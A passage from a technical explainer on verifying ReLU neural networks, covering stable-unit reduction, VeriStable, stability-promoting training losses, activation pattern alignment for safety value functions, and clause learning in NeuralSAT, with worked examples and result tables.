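| CIFAR-100, residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 14.3 s | 5.7 s |

The largest network shrank by a factor of 40 but became only 2.5 times as fast to verify. α,β-CROWN never splits stable units, so removing them makes each bound quicker to compute without reducing the number of possible patterns. Rewriting convolutional layers as fully connected ones can also slow the computation.

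The reduction helped other tools more. PRIMA, an incomplete verifier whose running time depends strongly on layer width, proved 98 properties with the reduction and 61 without it. VeriNet, which uses branch and bound, proved 102 with it and 81 without, but 18 of the 21 additional proofs were for two networks that it could not read until the reduction rewrote them.

Tighter bounds would not have helped much. When Zhong and colleagues tightened them by optimising the slopes of the relaxation, the reduced fully connected network in the table shrank by another 9%. The other networks they could test shrank by about 3% or less, while the reduction took 6 to 22 times as long.

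### Units that become stable during the search

Some ReLUs are unstable over the whole input set but have only one possible phase once the verifier has fixed the phases of a few others. In the three-unit example, the third unit must be inactive if the sum and difference units are both inactive. The verifier cannot use this fact in a reduction before the search, because the third unit is active elsewhere in the square.

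VeriStable, which Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, developed from NeuralSAT, looks for such units while it searches. For a given partial pattern, it does the following:

1. Write the network as a MILP with the partial pattern's phases already fixed.
2. Rank the units whose phase is open, putting those with a bound close to zero first, since they need the least tightening.
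3. Select the first 64 units.
4. For each one, use a solver to tighten the bound closer to zero. If the range no longer crosses zero, fix the phase.
5. Otherwise, tighten the other bound and check again.

In a small example by Duong and colleagues, bound propagation places one of four pre-activations between −0.16 and 0.9. The solver raises the lower bound to 0, so the unit is always active and at most eight of the 16 patterns remain.

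A phase fixed in this way is valid for every completion of the partial pattern, but not necessarily for other parts of the search. If the solver cannot improve a bound, VeriStable keeps the old one, which is still correct. Other verifiers find some of these phases through iterative propagation before the search, or while simulating splits for lookahead branching.

Duong and colleagues measured the benefit on robustness queries for digit classifiers. They kept only queries that neither α,β-CROWN nor MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, could solve within 200 seconds. At least one verifier in the study solved 51 of the remaining 90 queries. The table covers those 51, with a limit of 900 seconds each. If a verifier did not solve a query, the query counts as 900 seconds in the averages.

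| Version | Queries solved, of 51 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| Stabilisation only | 6 | 833 s |
| Parallel search only | 14 | 713 s |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 s |
| All three | 48 | 330 s |

Parallel search works on many partial patterns at once. When a search grows too large, a verifier can restart it with a different order of splits, keeping the phase combinations it has already ruled out.

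Stabilisation alone solved only two more queries than NeuralSAT, but adding it to parallel search solved 24 more. Duong and colleagues explain that stabilisation narrows the search tree, so a parallel search can cover more of it at each step. Stabilisation took a noticeable share of the running time and usually fixed only a few units per call. It fixed the most units early in the search, where each fixed phase can remove the most work.

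Across six benchmarks, VeriStable solved 576 of 580 queries and α,β-CROWN solved 565. Most of this difference comes from the benchmark just described, where VeriStable solved 48 and α,β-CROWN solved 40. That benchmark puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because Duong and colleagues removed everything it could solve quickly. On the other five benchmarks, both tools proved 392 properties, and VeriStable found 136 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 133.

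### A training loss for stability

VeriStable and REDNet can use only the stable units that a trained network already has. Xiao and colleagues changed the training to produce more of them.

A unit with pre-activation bounds l and u is stable if both have the same sign. The product sign(u)·sign(l) is then 1, and it is −1 if the unit is unstable. Training lowers a loss, so a natural penalty would be

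−sign(u)·sign(l)

This penalty jumps between two values and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent cannot tell which way to change the weights. The product u·l has the same sign but changes smoothly. Xiao and colleagues put it into tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and obtain the penalty

−tanh(1 + u·l)

In the two-unit example, both pre-activations range from −2 to 2 over the full square, so each unit has u·l = −4 and a penalty of nearly 1. On the smaller box, both range from 0.25 to 1.25, and each unit's penalty is about −0.86.

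The 1 inside the function moves its steepest point to u·l = −1, so the penalty changes fastest for moderately unstable units. At u·l = −4, the slope is only about a hundredth as steep. Training can lower the penalty by changing a bias to move the range away from zero. It can also narrow the range, which may leave the unit unstable but tightens its triangle relaxation.

The training loss is the usual classification loss plus a weight times the sum of these penalties. Interval arithmetic computes l and u for each training image from the range each pixel may take. It uses only simple steps such as matrix multiplications, so gradients can pass through it. Its ranges contain the true ranges, so every unstable unit is identified as unstable, but some stable units are penalized unnecessarily. Training this way does not affect the soundness of verification, because the verifier computes its own bounds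 afterward.

### Separating sparsity from stability

Xiao and colleagues added their training methods one at a time on MNIST, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They started with adversarial training, which trains a network to classify deliberately altered images correctly. They then added two methods that make the weights sparse, meaning that many are zero. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights, and small-weight pruning sets weights below 0.001 to zero.

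The next addition, ReLU pruning, addresses stability by replacing a unit with zero if fewer than 10% of the training images activate it, and removing its ReLU if fewer than 10% leave it inactive. The stability loss was added last. Each row of the table includes all the methods above it, and "proved" means the share of test images for which a MILP verifier proved robustness.

| Method added | Test accuracy | Proved | Average unstable ReLUs | Average solving time |
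|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| L1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 21.99 s |
| Small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.71 s |
| ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.43 s |
| Stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.49 s |

The first row covers only 100 images because verification took so long, with a limit of one hour per image. The other rows cover all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. Sparsity raised the proved share from 19% to 89.13% even though the verifier had only a thirtieth of the time per image. The average times in the first two rows are not directly comparable, because unsolved queries count at their full time limit.

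Sparse weights help partly by reducing the number of variables in the verifier's linear programs. This effect is clear in small-weight pruning, which nearly halved the solving time but left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged. L1 regularisation also removed two thirds of the unstable ReLUs, so some of its gain comes from stability. Adding the stability loss then cut the solving time by a factor of 13 and lowered test accuracy by 0.26 percentage points.

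These times exclude computing bounds and setting up the MILP, which took 9.61 seconds per image without the stability loss and 4.98 seconds with it. When those steps are included, the total fell from about 16 seconds to 5.5, a speedup of about three times rather than 13.

The share of images proved robust increased because verification became faster, not because the network became more robust. Without the stability loss, the verifier found counterexamples for 5.55% of the images and ran out of time on 2.87%. With it, the verifier found counterexamples for 5.62% and ran out of time on only 0.05%.

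The stability loss made solving eight times as fast for an allowed change of 0.2 and four times as fast for 0.3. Giving the loss more weight can increase the speedup. At an allowed change of 0.1, a network trained with more weight on the loss had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as a network trained without it and was 65 times as fast to verify, but its test accuracy was one percentage point lower.

### The cost on harder images

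Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10. In the table, the networks without the stability loss still use adversarial training, ReLU pruning and both sparsity methods. "Withstood attack" is the share of images that the network still classified correctly after a 40-step search for a harmful change.

| Allowed change | Stability loss | Test accuracy | Withstood attack | Proved | Average unstable ReLUs | Average solving time |
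|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | no | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% | 360 | 21.75 s |
| 2/255 | yes | 61.12% | 49.92% | 45.93% | 234 | 13.50 s |
| 8/255 | no | 50.69% | 31.28% | 7.09% | 666 | 82.91 s |
| 8/255 | yes | 40.45% | 26.78% | 20.27% | 54 | 22.33 s |

At 8/255, the share of images proved robust nearly tripled, but test accuracy fell by ten percentage points and fewer images withstood the attack. The network became easier to verify but less robust, as measured by the attack. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than a digit classifier. At 2/255, accuracy fell by 3.5 points, while the share of images proved robust rose by 0.4 points.

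Certified training had already produced better results on CIFAR-10. It computes a relaxed bound on the worst possible output for each training image and trains the network to improve that bound. Xiao and colleagues cite a network that Mirman and colleagues trained this way, also in 2018, which had a test accuracy of 54.20% and a proved share of 35.20%. The allowed change was slightly smaller, 7.65/255, and the result covers 500 images, but these differences are unlikely to explain the 15-point gap.

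A network trained to be certified with one relaxation may be hard to verify with another. Xiao and colleagues note that one certification method proved less than 10% of images robust on a network trained for a different method. Their stability loss avoids this dependence because it reduces the number of unstable ReLUs, which helps any complete verifier.

Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that robust and certified training also produce stable units. After reduction, 2.5% to 10.4% of the ReLUs remained in the five networks trained with such methods, compared with 9.1% to 64.6% in the seven trained without them. The networks also differ in size, structure and allowed input change, so the training method may explain only part of the gap.

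### Later training methods

*Training for Verification* (Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, 2024) compared the stability loss with two newer methods. Both find units that are nearly stable, such as one whose pre-activation ranges from −0.2 to 2.2. Bias shaping changes the unit's bias, and increasing it by 0.2 would make this unit always active. Stable pruning removes the unit and continues training so that the remaining units can compensate.

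Xu and colleagues combined the three methods with six ways of estimating which units are unstable. Two run the network on sample inputs, either the training images or altered copies of them. The other four compute bounds, using methods that range from plain interval arithmetic to more precise relaxations. Sampling can miss a phase that occurs only on inputs outside the sample, while bounds can allow phases that never occur.

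The experiments covered all 18 combinations, with three verifiers and three network architectures. The verifiers solved up to five times as many queries and ran up to 14 times as fast, with no loss of test accuracy or increase in training time. Accepting a modest loss of accuracy brought larger gains.

A drawback of the stability loss is that its bounds depend on how much the pixels may change. A unit that is stable for a change of 0.1 may be unstable for 0.2. In 2025, Liu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, proposed a method that does not compute bounds during training. Like activation pattern alignment, it compares what the units do on neighbouring inputs:

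1. Start from a random altered copy of the training image, within the allowed change.
2. Adjust the copy in several gradient steps to make the network's units behave as differently as possible on the two images.
3. Measure how similar the pre-activations are in each hidden layer, giving smaller layers more weight, and how similar the two outputs are.
4. Change the network's weights to increase this similarity and classify the original image correctly.

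Step 3 uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is smooth enough for gradient descent but only approximates agreement between phases. For example, if two units have pre-activations 10 and 0.1 on one image and 10 and −0.1 on the other, the cosine similarity is 0.9998 even though the second unit has changed phase.

The table shows results for two MNIST networks, one with about 160,000 parameters and one with 1.9 million. Madry and TRADES are forms of adversarial training. "Stable" is the share of stable ReLUs for an allowed change of 0.1. The verifier is α,β-CROWN.

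| Training | Small: stable | Small: proved at 0.1 | Small: proved at 0.2 | Large: stable | Large: proved at 0.1 | Large: proved at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 72.0% | 96.6% | 89.5% | 78.4% | 94.5% | 2.3% |
| Madry | 84.7% | 95.0% | 86.7% | 69.3% | 87.8% | 0.2% |
| Stability loss | 68.0% | 96.4% | 79.0% | 48.4% | 86.0% | 1.5% |
| Behaviour consistency | 84.7% | 97.2% | 92.2% | 92.1% | 96.6% | 46.3% |

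All these networks have a test accuracy between 98.2% and 99.3%. The new method made the largest gain on the large network at 0.2, where it raised the proved share from at most 2.3% to 46.3%. At 0.1, the same network took an average of 4.0 seconds to verify when trained with the new method, compared with 9.2 seconds with TRADES and 20.6 seconds with the stability loss.

Surprisingly, the networks trained with the stability loss have the fewest stable units at 0.1. Different settings may explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues used default settings for every method in this comparison, whereas Xiao and colleagues got their best results by choosing the weight of the loss separately for each allowed change and combining the loss with sparsity and pruning.

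The share of stable ReLUs also doesn't determine how many properties a verifier can prove. On the small network, Madry training and behaviour consistency training both made 84.7% of the ReLUs stable, but α,β-CROWN proved 95.0% of the properties after Madry training and 97.2% after consistency training. No verifier can prove robustness for an image that the network already misclassified or for which an attack changed its answer. Such images made up 4.1% of the total after Madry training and 2.3% after consistency training.

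## Does aligning the patterns of neighbouring inputs during training speed up verification?

Training every ReLU to be stable would ruin networks whose units must change phase, such as neural value functions, which mark the safe states of a controlled system. Activation pattern alignment (APA), a training method by Yang and colleagues, allows units to change phase but discourages them from doing so in many places. It penalises a unit whose phase differs between two nearby inputs, whereas the ReLU stability loss penalises a unit that can take both phases within the input set.

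The value V(x) is the maximum of the safety constraint h along the path starting at x. If a car will leave its lane in three steps, V is already positive, even though h is still negative. In several tasks, a position has to stay between a lower and an upper limit, so V should be at most zero in the middle and positive near both ends. An affine function cannot have this shape, because it changes sign at most once along a line. The network therefore needs more than one activation pattern, so some of its units have to change phase inside the state space.

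Yang and colleagues train such a network in three stages:

1. Pre-training fits it to a discounted form of the equation V(x) = max(h(x), V(x′)), where x′ is the next state.
2. Adversarial training uses gradients to search for many counterexamples at once and corrects the network on them.
3. When this search finds no more counterexamples, a MILP solver tries to verify the network. Any counterexample it finds goes back into training.

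APA adds its penalty in the first stage. The third stage may run the solver many times, so faster verification can save time on each run. One robot arm task needed 15 runs before the solver found a proof.

### The penalty

For each batch of N random states, the method does the following:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each state, which gives a nearby second state.
2. Run the network on both states. Call a unit's pre-activation p on the original state and q on the noisy one.
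3. For each hidden unit and each pair of states, compute min(p·q, 0) / min([p·q], −ε).
4. Add up these terms, multiply the sum by α/N and add the result to the training loss.

The square brackets mean that gradient descent treats the product in the denominator as a fixed number. The constant ε is 0.0001 and prevents division by numbers very close to zero.

If p and q have the same sign, the numerator is zero and the unit adds nothing to the penalty. If they have different signs and their product is below −ε, the numerator equals the denominator, so the term is 1. The penalty is therefore roughly α times the average number of units that change phase between a state and its noisy copy.

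As with the stability loss, a plain count would give gradient descent no direction. APA avoids this by letting the gradient pass through the numerator alone. In the two-unit example, suppose the state is (0.30, 0.25) and the noisy copy is (0.22, 0.30). The sum unit's pre-activations are 0.55 and 0.52, which have the same sign, so it adds nothing. The difference unit's are 0.05 and −0.08. Their product is negative (−0.004), so the term is 1.

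Suppose that training changes only the difference unit's bias, by a small amount t. With the denominator fixed at −0.004, the term becomes

(0.05 + t)·(−0.08 + t) / (−0.004) ≈ 1 + 7.5·t

Gradient descent therefore lowers the bias. Once the bias has fallen by more than 0.05, the unit's boundary has moved past the state that was closer to it, so both pre-activations are negative and the term is zero.

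The denominator also gives more weight to pairs near the boundary, where a unit needs only a small change to agree. For a pair ten times as far from the boundary, with pre-activations 0.5 and −0.8, the same calculation gives 1 + 0.75·t, a slope only a tenth as steep. If the penalty were −p·q, the distant pair would have the steeper slope, 0.3 compared with 0.03.

### What the penalty shortens

Moving a boundary past one pair of states can bring it between another pair, so over many random pairs, the average penalty falls only if less of the boundary lies inside the state space. For a difference unit with bias b, the boundary is a diagonal line of length (2 − |b|)·√2 in the square. With b = 0, about 5.6% of random pairs put this unit in different phases. With b = −1, the line is half as long and the share is about 2.8%. At b = −2, the line reaches a corner and the unit is stable. The main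 training loss works against this movement wherever fitting V requires the unit's bend.

Shorter boundaries usually mean fewer patterns, but the number of patterns can change while the boundary length stays the same. In the three-unit example, the boundary of ReLU(x1 − 0.5) is a vertical line of length 2, and the network has seven patterns. Replacing that unit with ReLU(x1) leaves the length at 2 but reduces the number of full-dimensional regions to six, because all three lines now meet at the origin. APA would treat the two networks almost alike.

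### Nine control tasks

Yang and colleagues tested APA on Cersyve-9, a set of nine control tasks that they assembled. The last column of the table gives the share of truly safe states that the final network, trained with APA and verified, marks as safe. Yang and colleagues estimated this share by simulating 100 steps from random states.

| Task | What must not happen | State dimensions | Dynamics | Safe states marked |
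|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | position leaves its limits | 2 | linear | 94.0% |
| Pendulum | angle leaves its limits | 2 | nonlinear | 96.2% |
| Unicycle | collision with a round obstacle | 3 | nonlinear | 91.1% |
| Lane Keep | car's position or heading leaves its limits | 4 | linear | 75.0% |
| Quadrotor | height or roll angle leaves its limits | 4 | nonlinear | 90.6% |
| Cart Pole | cart position or pole angle leaves its limits | 4 | nonlinear | 40.4% |
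| Point Mass | collision with a round obstacle | 4 | nonlinear | 59.4% |
| Robot Arm | arm reaches too far towards a wall | 6 | linear | 40.3% |
| Robot Dog | collision with an obstacle | 5 | nonlinear | 87.2% |

A verified network may fail to mark some safe states as safe, because the proof only has to cover the states that the network does mark. On Cart Pole and Robot Arm, the networks leave out more than half of the safe states.

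The MILP encoding requires every part of the system to be piecewise linear, so when the dynamics are nonlinear, Yang and colleagues train a second network to predict how the state changes in one time step. The proof applies to this learned model of the system, and they leave accounting for its approximation error to future work.

The value and dynamics networks each have two hidden layers of 32 units. To check that the system stays in the marked set, the solver needs V at both the current state and the next state, which takes 128 ReLUs. The dynamics network adds 64 on the nonlinear tasks, and the limits on the control input add a few more. The total is small compared with an image classifier, but few of these ReLUs are likely to be stable over the entire state space.

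### Fewer patterns, and a less accurate model

Yang and colleagues estimated the number of patterns by running each network on a million random states and counting the distinct patterns. They compared APA with two other penalties, weight decay and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) loss. Weight decay penalises large weights. The SNR loss, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, was designed for certified training and makes a network's units vary less under noise.

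Compared with training without any penalty, APA reduced the number of patterns by a factor of about five on average in the dynamics networks, and by a factor of about four in the value networks. The SNR loss increased the number in both kinds of network. Weight decay increased it in the dynamics networks but reduced it substantially in the value networks, though by less than APA did.

Sampling can miss patterns and so underestimate their number, which probably makes APA look less effective than it is. With two inputs and 64 units, the one-layer formula gives 2,081 regions, so a million samples should find nearly all of them. With six inputs, as in Robot Arm, the formula gives about 83 million regions, but a million samples can find at most a million. The undercount is larger for networks with more patterns, so it narrows the measured gap between a network trained with APA and one trained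 without it.

Raising α reduces the number of patterns but makes the networks perform worse. As Yang and colleagues raised α from zero to 0.001, the number of patterns in the dynamics networks fell quickly. Above 0.001, it fell more slowly, while the prediction error rose at an increasing rate. They recommend values between 0.001 and 0.01 for dynamics networks and around 0.0001 for value networks, where a larger α makes the final network mark fewer states as safe.

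Prediction error in a dynamics network matters more than a small loss of accuracy in a classifier, because the safety proof assumes that the model predicts the next state correctly. A stronger penalty makes the proof easier to find, but the proof then describes the real system less accurately. Of the three methods, APA still had the best combination of few patterns and low error, with a much lower prediction error than weight decay or the SNR loss.

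### Verification times

The table shows the solver's time in seconds for the final run, which proved that the conditions hold. Yang and colleagues trained the value network, and on the nonlinear tasks also the dynamics network, with the penalty named at the top of each column. All runs used an eight-core processor.

| Task | APA | Weight decay | No penalty | SNR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
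| Pendulum | 3.9 | 0.9 | 30.0 | 13.6 |
| Unicycle | 11.6 | 12.4 | 2,597.5 | 393.3 |
| Lane Keep | 1.4 | 8.0 | 202.4 | 1,540.9 |
| Quadrotor | 2.9 | 141.0 | timeout | timeout |
| Cart Pole | 171.5 | 133.2 | timeout | 1,009.1 |
| Point Mass | 48.2 | 61.2 | 1,216.6 | timeout |
| Robot Arm | 5.5 | 7.0 | 178.3 | 1,071.8 |
| Robot Dog | 311.9 | 1,043.9 | timeout | iteration limit |

Compared with training without a penalty, APA made verification 224 times as fast on Unicycle and 145 times as fast on Lane Keep. On the six tasks where verification produced a proof both with APA and without a penalty, the median speed-up was 29-fold.

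Weight decay is a much stronger baseline, and it is a standard option in machine-learning software. Verification was faster with weight decay than with APA on Double Integrator, Pendulum and Cart Pole, and at most 27% slower on Unicycle, Point Mass and Robot Arm. On the other three tasks, APA was faster by a factor of 3.3 on Robot Dog, 5.7 on Lane Keep and 49 on Quadrotor. Across all nine tasks, APA's median speedup over weight decay was a factor of 1.3.

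Even that advantage may come partly from tuning. Yang and colleagues tried several values of α for APA but list only one setting for weight decay. They also give only one time for each task and method, and don't report how much it varies between training runs. Chance could easily explain a 27% difference, but hardly a 224-fold one.

The timeouts are harder to interpret than the times. A timeout means that fine-tuning (the second and third training stages) took more than two hours. Fine-tuning includes every failed run of the solver, so a timeout can result from slow verification or from training that keeps producing new counterexamples. Yang and colleagues list Quadrotor among the tasks on which APA made verification more than 100 times as fast, but the version without a penalty never reached a final verification that could be timed.

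Another of their experiments shows how much the timeouts depend on the rest of the training. It used a simpler search for counterexamples and removed a term that keeps the marked set from shrinking. Quadrotor then finished without APA, although it took roughly an hour and a half, about 100 times as long as with the full method. In the table above, Point Mass reached a proof without a penalty, but it timed out in this simpler setup.

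### Do fewer patterns explain the shorter times?

Yang and colleagues plotted verification time against the number of patterns and found an approximately linear relationship. They see this as consistent with how a MILP solver works, since it branches on the phases of the ReLUs. However, the plot combines networks from different tasks. Tasks with more state dimensions tend to have more patterns, but they also have a larger space to search and looser bounds, so verification time would rise with the number of patterns even if the patterns themselves had no effect.

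The SNR results are hard to reconcile with a simple link between the number of patterns and verification time. Yang and colleagues write that networks trained with this loss took longer to verify than networks trained without a penalty, as their larger number of patterns would suggest. That is true on Lane Keep and Robot Arm. But on Double Integrator, Pendulum and Unicycle, the SNR networks were two to seven times as fast to verify, and on Cart Pole, verification succeeded with the SNR loss but timed out without a penalty. The pattern counts are averages over several tasks, so the SNR loss may have reduced the number of patterns on these four. If it didn't, the networks with more patterns were faster to verify on these tasks.

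The speedup on Lane Keep also seems not to match the reduction in patterns, but here it is larger than expected. Lane Keep's dynamics are linear, so the only networks in the query are the two copies of V. If APA cut the patterns of each copy by the average factor of four, and the two reductions multiplied, the combined network would have 16 times fewer patterns, but the solver was 145 times as fast. APA may have removed more patterns on Lane Keep than on the average task, or the sampled count may understate the reduction.

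APA may also speed up verification in ways that the number of patterns doesn't reflect. When a boundary moves out of the state space, its unit becomes stable and the MILP needs one fewer 0-1 variable. When a boundary moves towards the edge, the unit stays unstable, but its pre-activation range becomes less balanced around zero and its triangle relaxation may become tighter. Weight decay can also tighten relaxations, because smaller weights give narrower pre-activation ranges. This could explain why it shortened verification on nonlinear tasks even though it increased the number of patterns in the dynamics networks. Yang and colleagues counted patterns but not stable units, so these effects can't be separated using their data.

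The Quadrotor results suggest that the dynamics network matters. To compare pattern counts, Yang and colleagues trained every value network with the same APA-trained dynamics network. With that dynamics network, verification succeeded on Quadrotor even without a penalty on the value network, but it timed out when neither network had a penalty. Each configuration was run only once, so this evidence is weak.

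A cleaner test would be to train many networks on the same task from different random starting weights, then compare their activation patterns, stable units and solving times.

### Other verifiers

All of these times come from one type of verifier, a MILP solver that uses pre-activation bounds from bound propagation. Yang and colleagues chose it because earlier results suggested that more advanced methods do worse on networks this small. The annual competition has since added the same control tasks as a benchmark, cersyve, so other tools have run on them. α,β-CROWN won the track that included cersyve in 2025, but that ranking combines 16 benchmarks, so it doesn't show which method is best for these tasks. α,β-CROWN can also use a MILP formulation on small networks.

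The competition also does not test APA. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark provides a pre-trained network and a fine-tuned one for each task. They describe no counterpart trained without APA. The pre-trained network probably has counterexamples and the fine-tuned one should have none, so comparing the two mainly reflects that difference.

The benchmark returned in 2026 with 12 queries. Their combined time limit was 0.3 hours, or about 90 seconds each, according to Ladner and colleagues' table of benchmarks. Even with APA, the MILP solver had needed longer than that for the final proofs on Cart Pole and Robot Dog.

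It is not known whether APA would help a verifier that splits inputs. Input splitting works best in low dimensions, and these tasks have at most six state dimensions. A search over small boxes also depends less directly on the number of patterns in the whole state space. Verifiers are also improving on this kind of problem. The α,β-CROWN team reports that a new way of discarding parts of the input set more than halved the running time when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

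The closest evidence from a different verifier comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues, whose behaviour consistency training helped α,β-CROWN verify image classifiers. Their method also trains the network's outputs to agree, which makes the network both more robust and easier to verify, so aligned phases may explain only part of the gain.

### Forcing one pattern on a region

APA makes phase changes less common but doesn't guarantee that any particular set of inputs is free of them. POLICE, which Balestriero and LeCun published in 2023, guarantees this for one convex region by changing the network's biases during training until the whole region has a single activation pattern. The network is then affine on the region, so a verifier doesn't need to split any ReLUs there.

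The method needs only the region's corners, because an affine function that is at least zero at every corner is at least zero everywhere between them. It works through the network layer by layer, so each layer's pre-activations are already affine on the region when the method reaches that layer.

In the two-unit example, take the box with x1 between 0.2 and 0.6 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.3. The sum unit is positive at all four corners. The difference unit has the values 0.3, −0.1, 0.7 and 0.3. Raising its bias by 0.1 makes all four at least zero, so both units are active on the whole box and the output there is

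y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 0.1) = 2·x1 + 0.1

An affine function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, so checking the four corners proves that y is at most 1.3 on the box, without a relaxation or a search. The new bias also changes the output outside the box, and further training has to compensate for this.

POLICE runs into trouble with more than one region. Activation regions are convex, so if two separate boxes have the same pattern, every point on a line between them has that pattern too. The network is then affine on the space between the boxes as well, where it may need a more complicated shape. Ataei, Cheong and Butscher (2025), in *mPOLICE*, solve this by giving each region its own pattern. During training, their method repeats these steps:

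1. For each region and unit, choose the phase that the unit has at most of the corners, or the phase given by its average pre-activation over the corners.
2. If two regions end up with identical patterns, change the chosen phase of a few units in one of them, preferably units whose pre-activations are close to zero.
3. Layer by layer, find the smallest change to the weights and biases that gives every unit its chosen phase at every corner.
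4. Continue training, with an added penalty for any corner where the output breaks the required condition.

Changing only the biases cannot always produce the desired activation patterns. For example, a unit with pre-activation x1 + b cannot be active at x1 = 1 and inactive at x1 = 2 for any b, because the pre-activation is larger at x1 = 2. A negative weight on x1 makes this pattern possible. Finding the best patterns and weights together is NP-hard, so Ataei and colleagues first choose the patterns with simple rules. The third step is then a quadratic program, a problem with linear constraints and a quadratic objective, which standard solvers handle well.

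Fixing the activation pattern makes the network affine on the region, but it does not ensure that the output satisfies the required condition. The fourth step makes this more likely without guaranteeing it, so someone still has to check the trained network's output at the region's corners. If the output satisfies the condition at every corner, it does so throughout the region, apart from rounding errors.

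This approach suits small regions where one affine function is good enough, such as a boundary on which a physical quantity must take a known value. It cannot replace APA for a value function. If the entire state space had one pattern, V would be affine and could not separate a range of positions from unsafe states on both sides. Dividing the state space into many small regions would allow a more flexible V, but the regions in mPOLICE must not overlap or touch, so the gaps between them would still need an ordinary verifier.

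Listing the corners of an input box is also practical only when the input has few dimensions. A box in the six-dimensional state space of Robot Arm has 64 corners, which a program can check instantly. The box around a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 corners, so a method that lists them cannot be used for the robustness queries that most verifiers compete on.

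## Can a verifier learn from the patterns it has ruled out?

Ordinary branch and bound keeps no information from the entries it discards, so it can prove the same fact many times. In the enlarged two-unit example, a verifier that splits the ten extra units first has 1,024 entries by the time it reaches the sum unit. For each one, it assumes the sum unit is inactive, gets a bound of 2 and discards the branch. One proof would have been enough, because the bound of 2 doesn't depend on the phases of the ten extra units.

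SAT solvers, which search for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, have the same problem. Since the 1990s they have reduced it with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). When a branch fails, the solver finds the choices that caused the failure and records that no solution can combine them. Several verifiers now do this with ReLU phases.

### Dividing the work between two solvers

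The verifier gives each unstable ReLU a Boolean variable, which is true if the unit is active and false if it is inactive. A literal is a variable or its negation, so it represents one phase of one unit. A clause joins literals with "or". The SAT solver works only with these variables and clauses, while a second program, the theory solver, does the arithmetic. Given a partial pattern, the theory solver uses a linear program or a relaxation to test whether an input with these phases could produce a forbidden output.

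Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Reluplex moved the case splits into the theory solver and so lost the benefit of clause learning. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, moves them back. It repeats five steps:

1. **Propagate.** If all literals of a clause but one are false, make the last one true. Continue until no clause forces anything new.
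2. **Check.** Bound the output for the current phases. If the bounds on the pre-activations leave another unit only one possible phase, fix that phase too.
3. **Decide.** If there is no contradiction, choose an open unit and assume one of its phases. Each decision starts a new numbered level.
4. **Analyse.** If there is a contradiction, trace it back to the assumptions that led to it and add a clause that forbids their combination.
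5. **Jump back.** Undo every level after the second most recent one that appears in the new clause. If the clause has only one literal, return to level 0, where no decisions are in force.

A contradiction at level 0 means the answer is UNSAT. If every unit has a phase and the linear program still has a solution, the answer is SAT.

Duong and colleagues illustrate the last two steps with five units and four existing clauses. If unit 1 is active, so is unit 2. If unit 2 is active, so is unit 4. If unit 1 is active and unit 5 is inactive, then unit 3 is active. Units 3 and 4 are never both active. Suppose the third decision made unit 5 inactive and the sixth makes unit 1 active. Propagation then activates units 2, 4 and 3, which violates the last clause. Only the third and sixth decisions contributed, so the new clause is "unit 1 is inactive or unit 5 is active". The solver undoes decisions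 four to six, and propagation makes unit 1 inactive. Branch and bound would have reversed only the sixth decision, and could have reached the same contradiction under other choices for the fourth and fifth.

### Learning in the two-unit example

For the property y ≤ 2.5, the run looks like this:

| Phases set | Bound on y | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | decide: sum unit inactive |
| sum unit inactive | 2 | contradiction; learn "the sum unit is active" |
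| sum unit active (propagated) | 3 | decide: difference unit inactive |
| sum unit active, difference unit inactive | 2 | contradiction; learn "the difference unit is active" |
| both active (propagated) | 2 | contradiction at level 0; return UNSAT |

The second contradiction first yields a clause with two literals, "the sum unit is inactive or the difference unit is active". But with the difference unit inactive, the sum unit's triangle already gives y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. The bound holds whatever the sum unit's phase, so the solver can drop that literal. (In this run, the first learned clause would also remove it, because it already states that the sum unit is active.)

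The five bounds are the same as in the branch-and-bound search, so learning saves nothing here, but it does in the enlarged example. Suppose the solver again decides the ten extra units first, then the sum unit. It reaches the first contradiction after 12 bounds and shortens the resulting clause to "the sum unit is active". It then jumps back to level 0 and computes 12 more bounds before it learns that the difference unit is active. One last bound, with both units active, finishes the proof. In total, the solver computes 25 bounds instead of 6,143, though it also has to shorten two clauses.

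### What a clause is true of

The clause "the sum unit is active" describes only counterexamples. It is correct because any input with y above 2.5 would have to activate the unit, even though the unit is inactive on half of the square. At (−1, 0), for example, its pre-activation is −1. The clause therefore cannot justify treating the unit as stable and replacing it in a reduced network.

The clause also depends on the property. For y ≤ 1.5 it would be wrong, since the input (0.9, −1) leaves the sum unit inactive and gives y = 1.9. Elsaleh and colleagues therefore define a conflict clause as one that the query logically implies, and work out when it stays valid for later queries. Within one query, the clause is sound because if the constraints of a set of phases have no common solution, any counterexample must differ in at least one of those phases. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid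 Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls such a set a "conflict core" when it is cut down from a longer list of assumed phases.

### Why full-length clauses prune nothing

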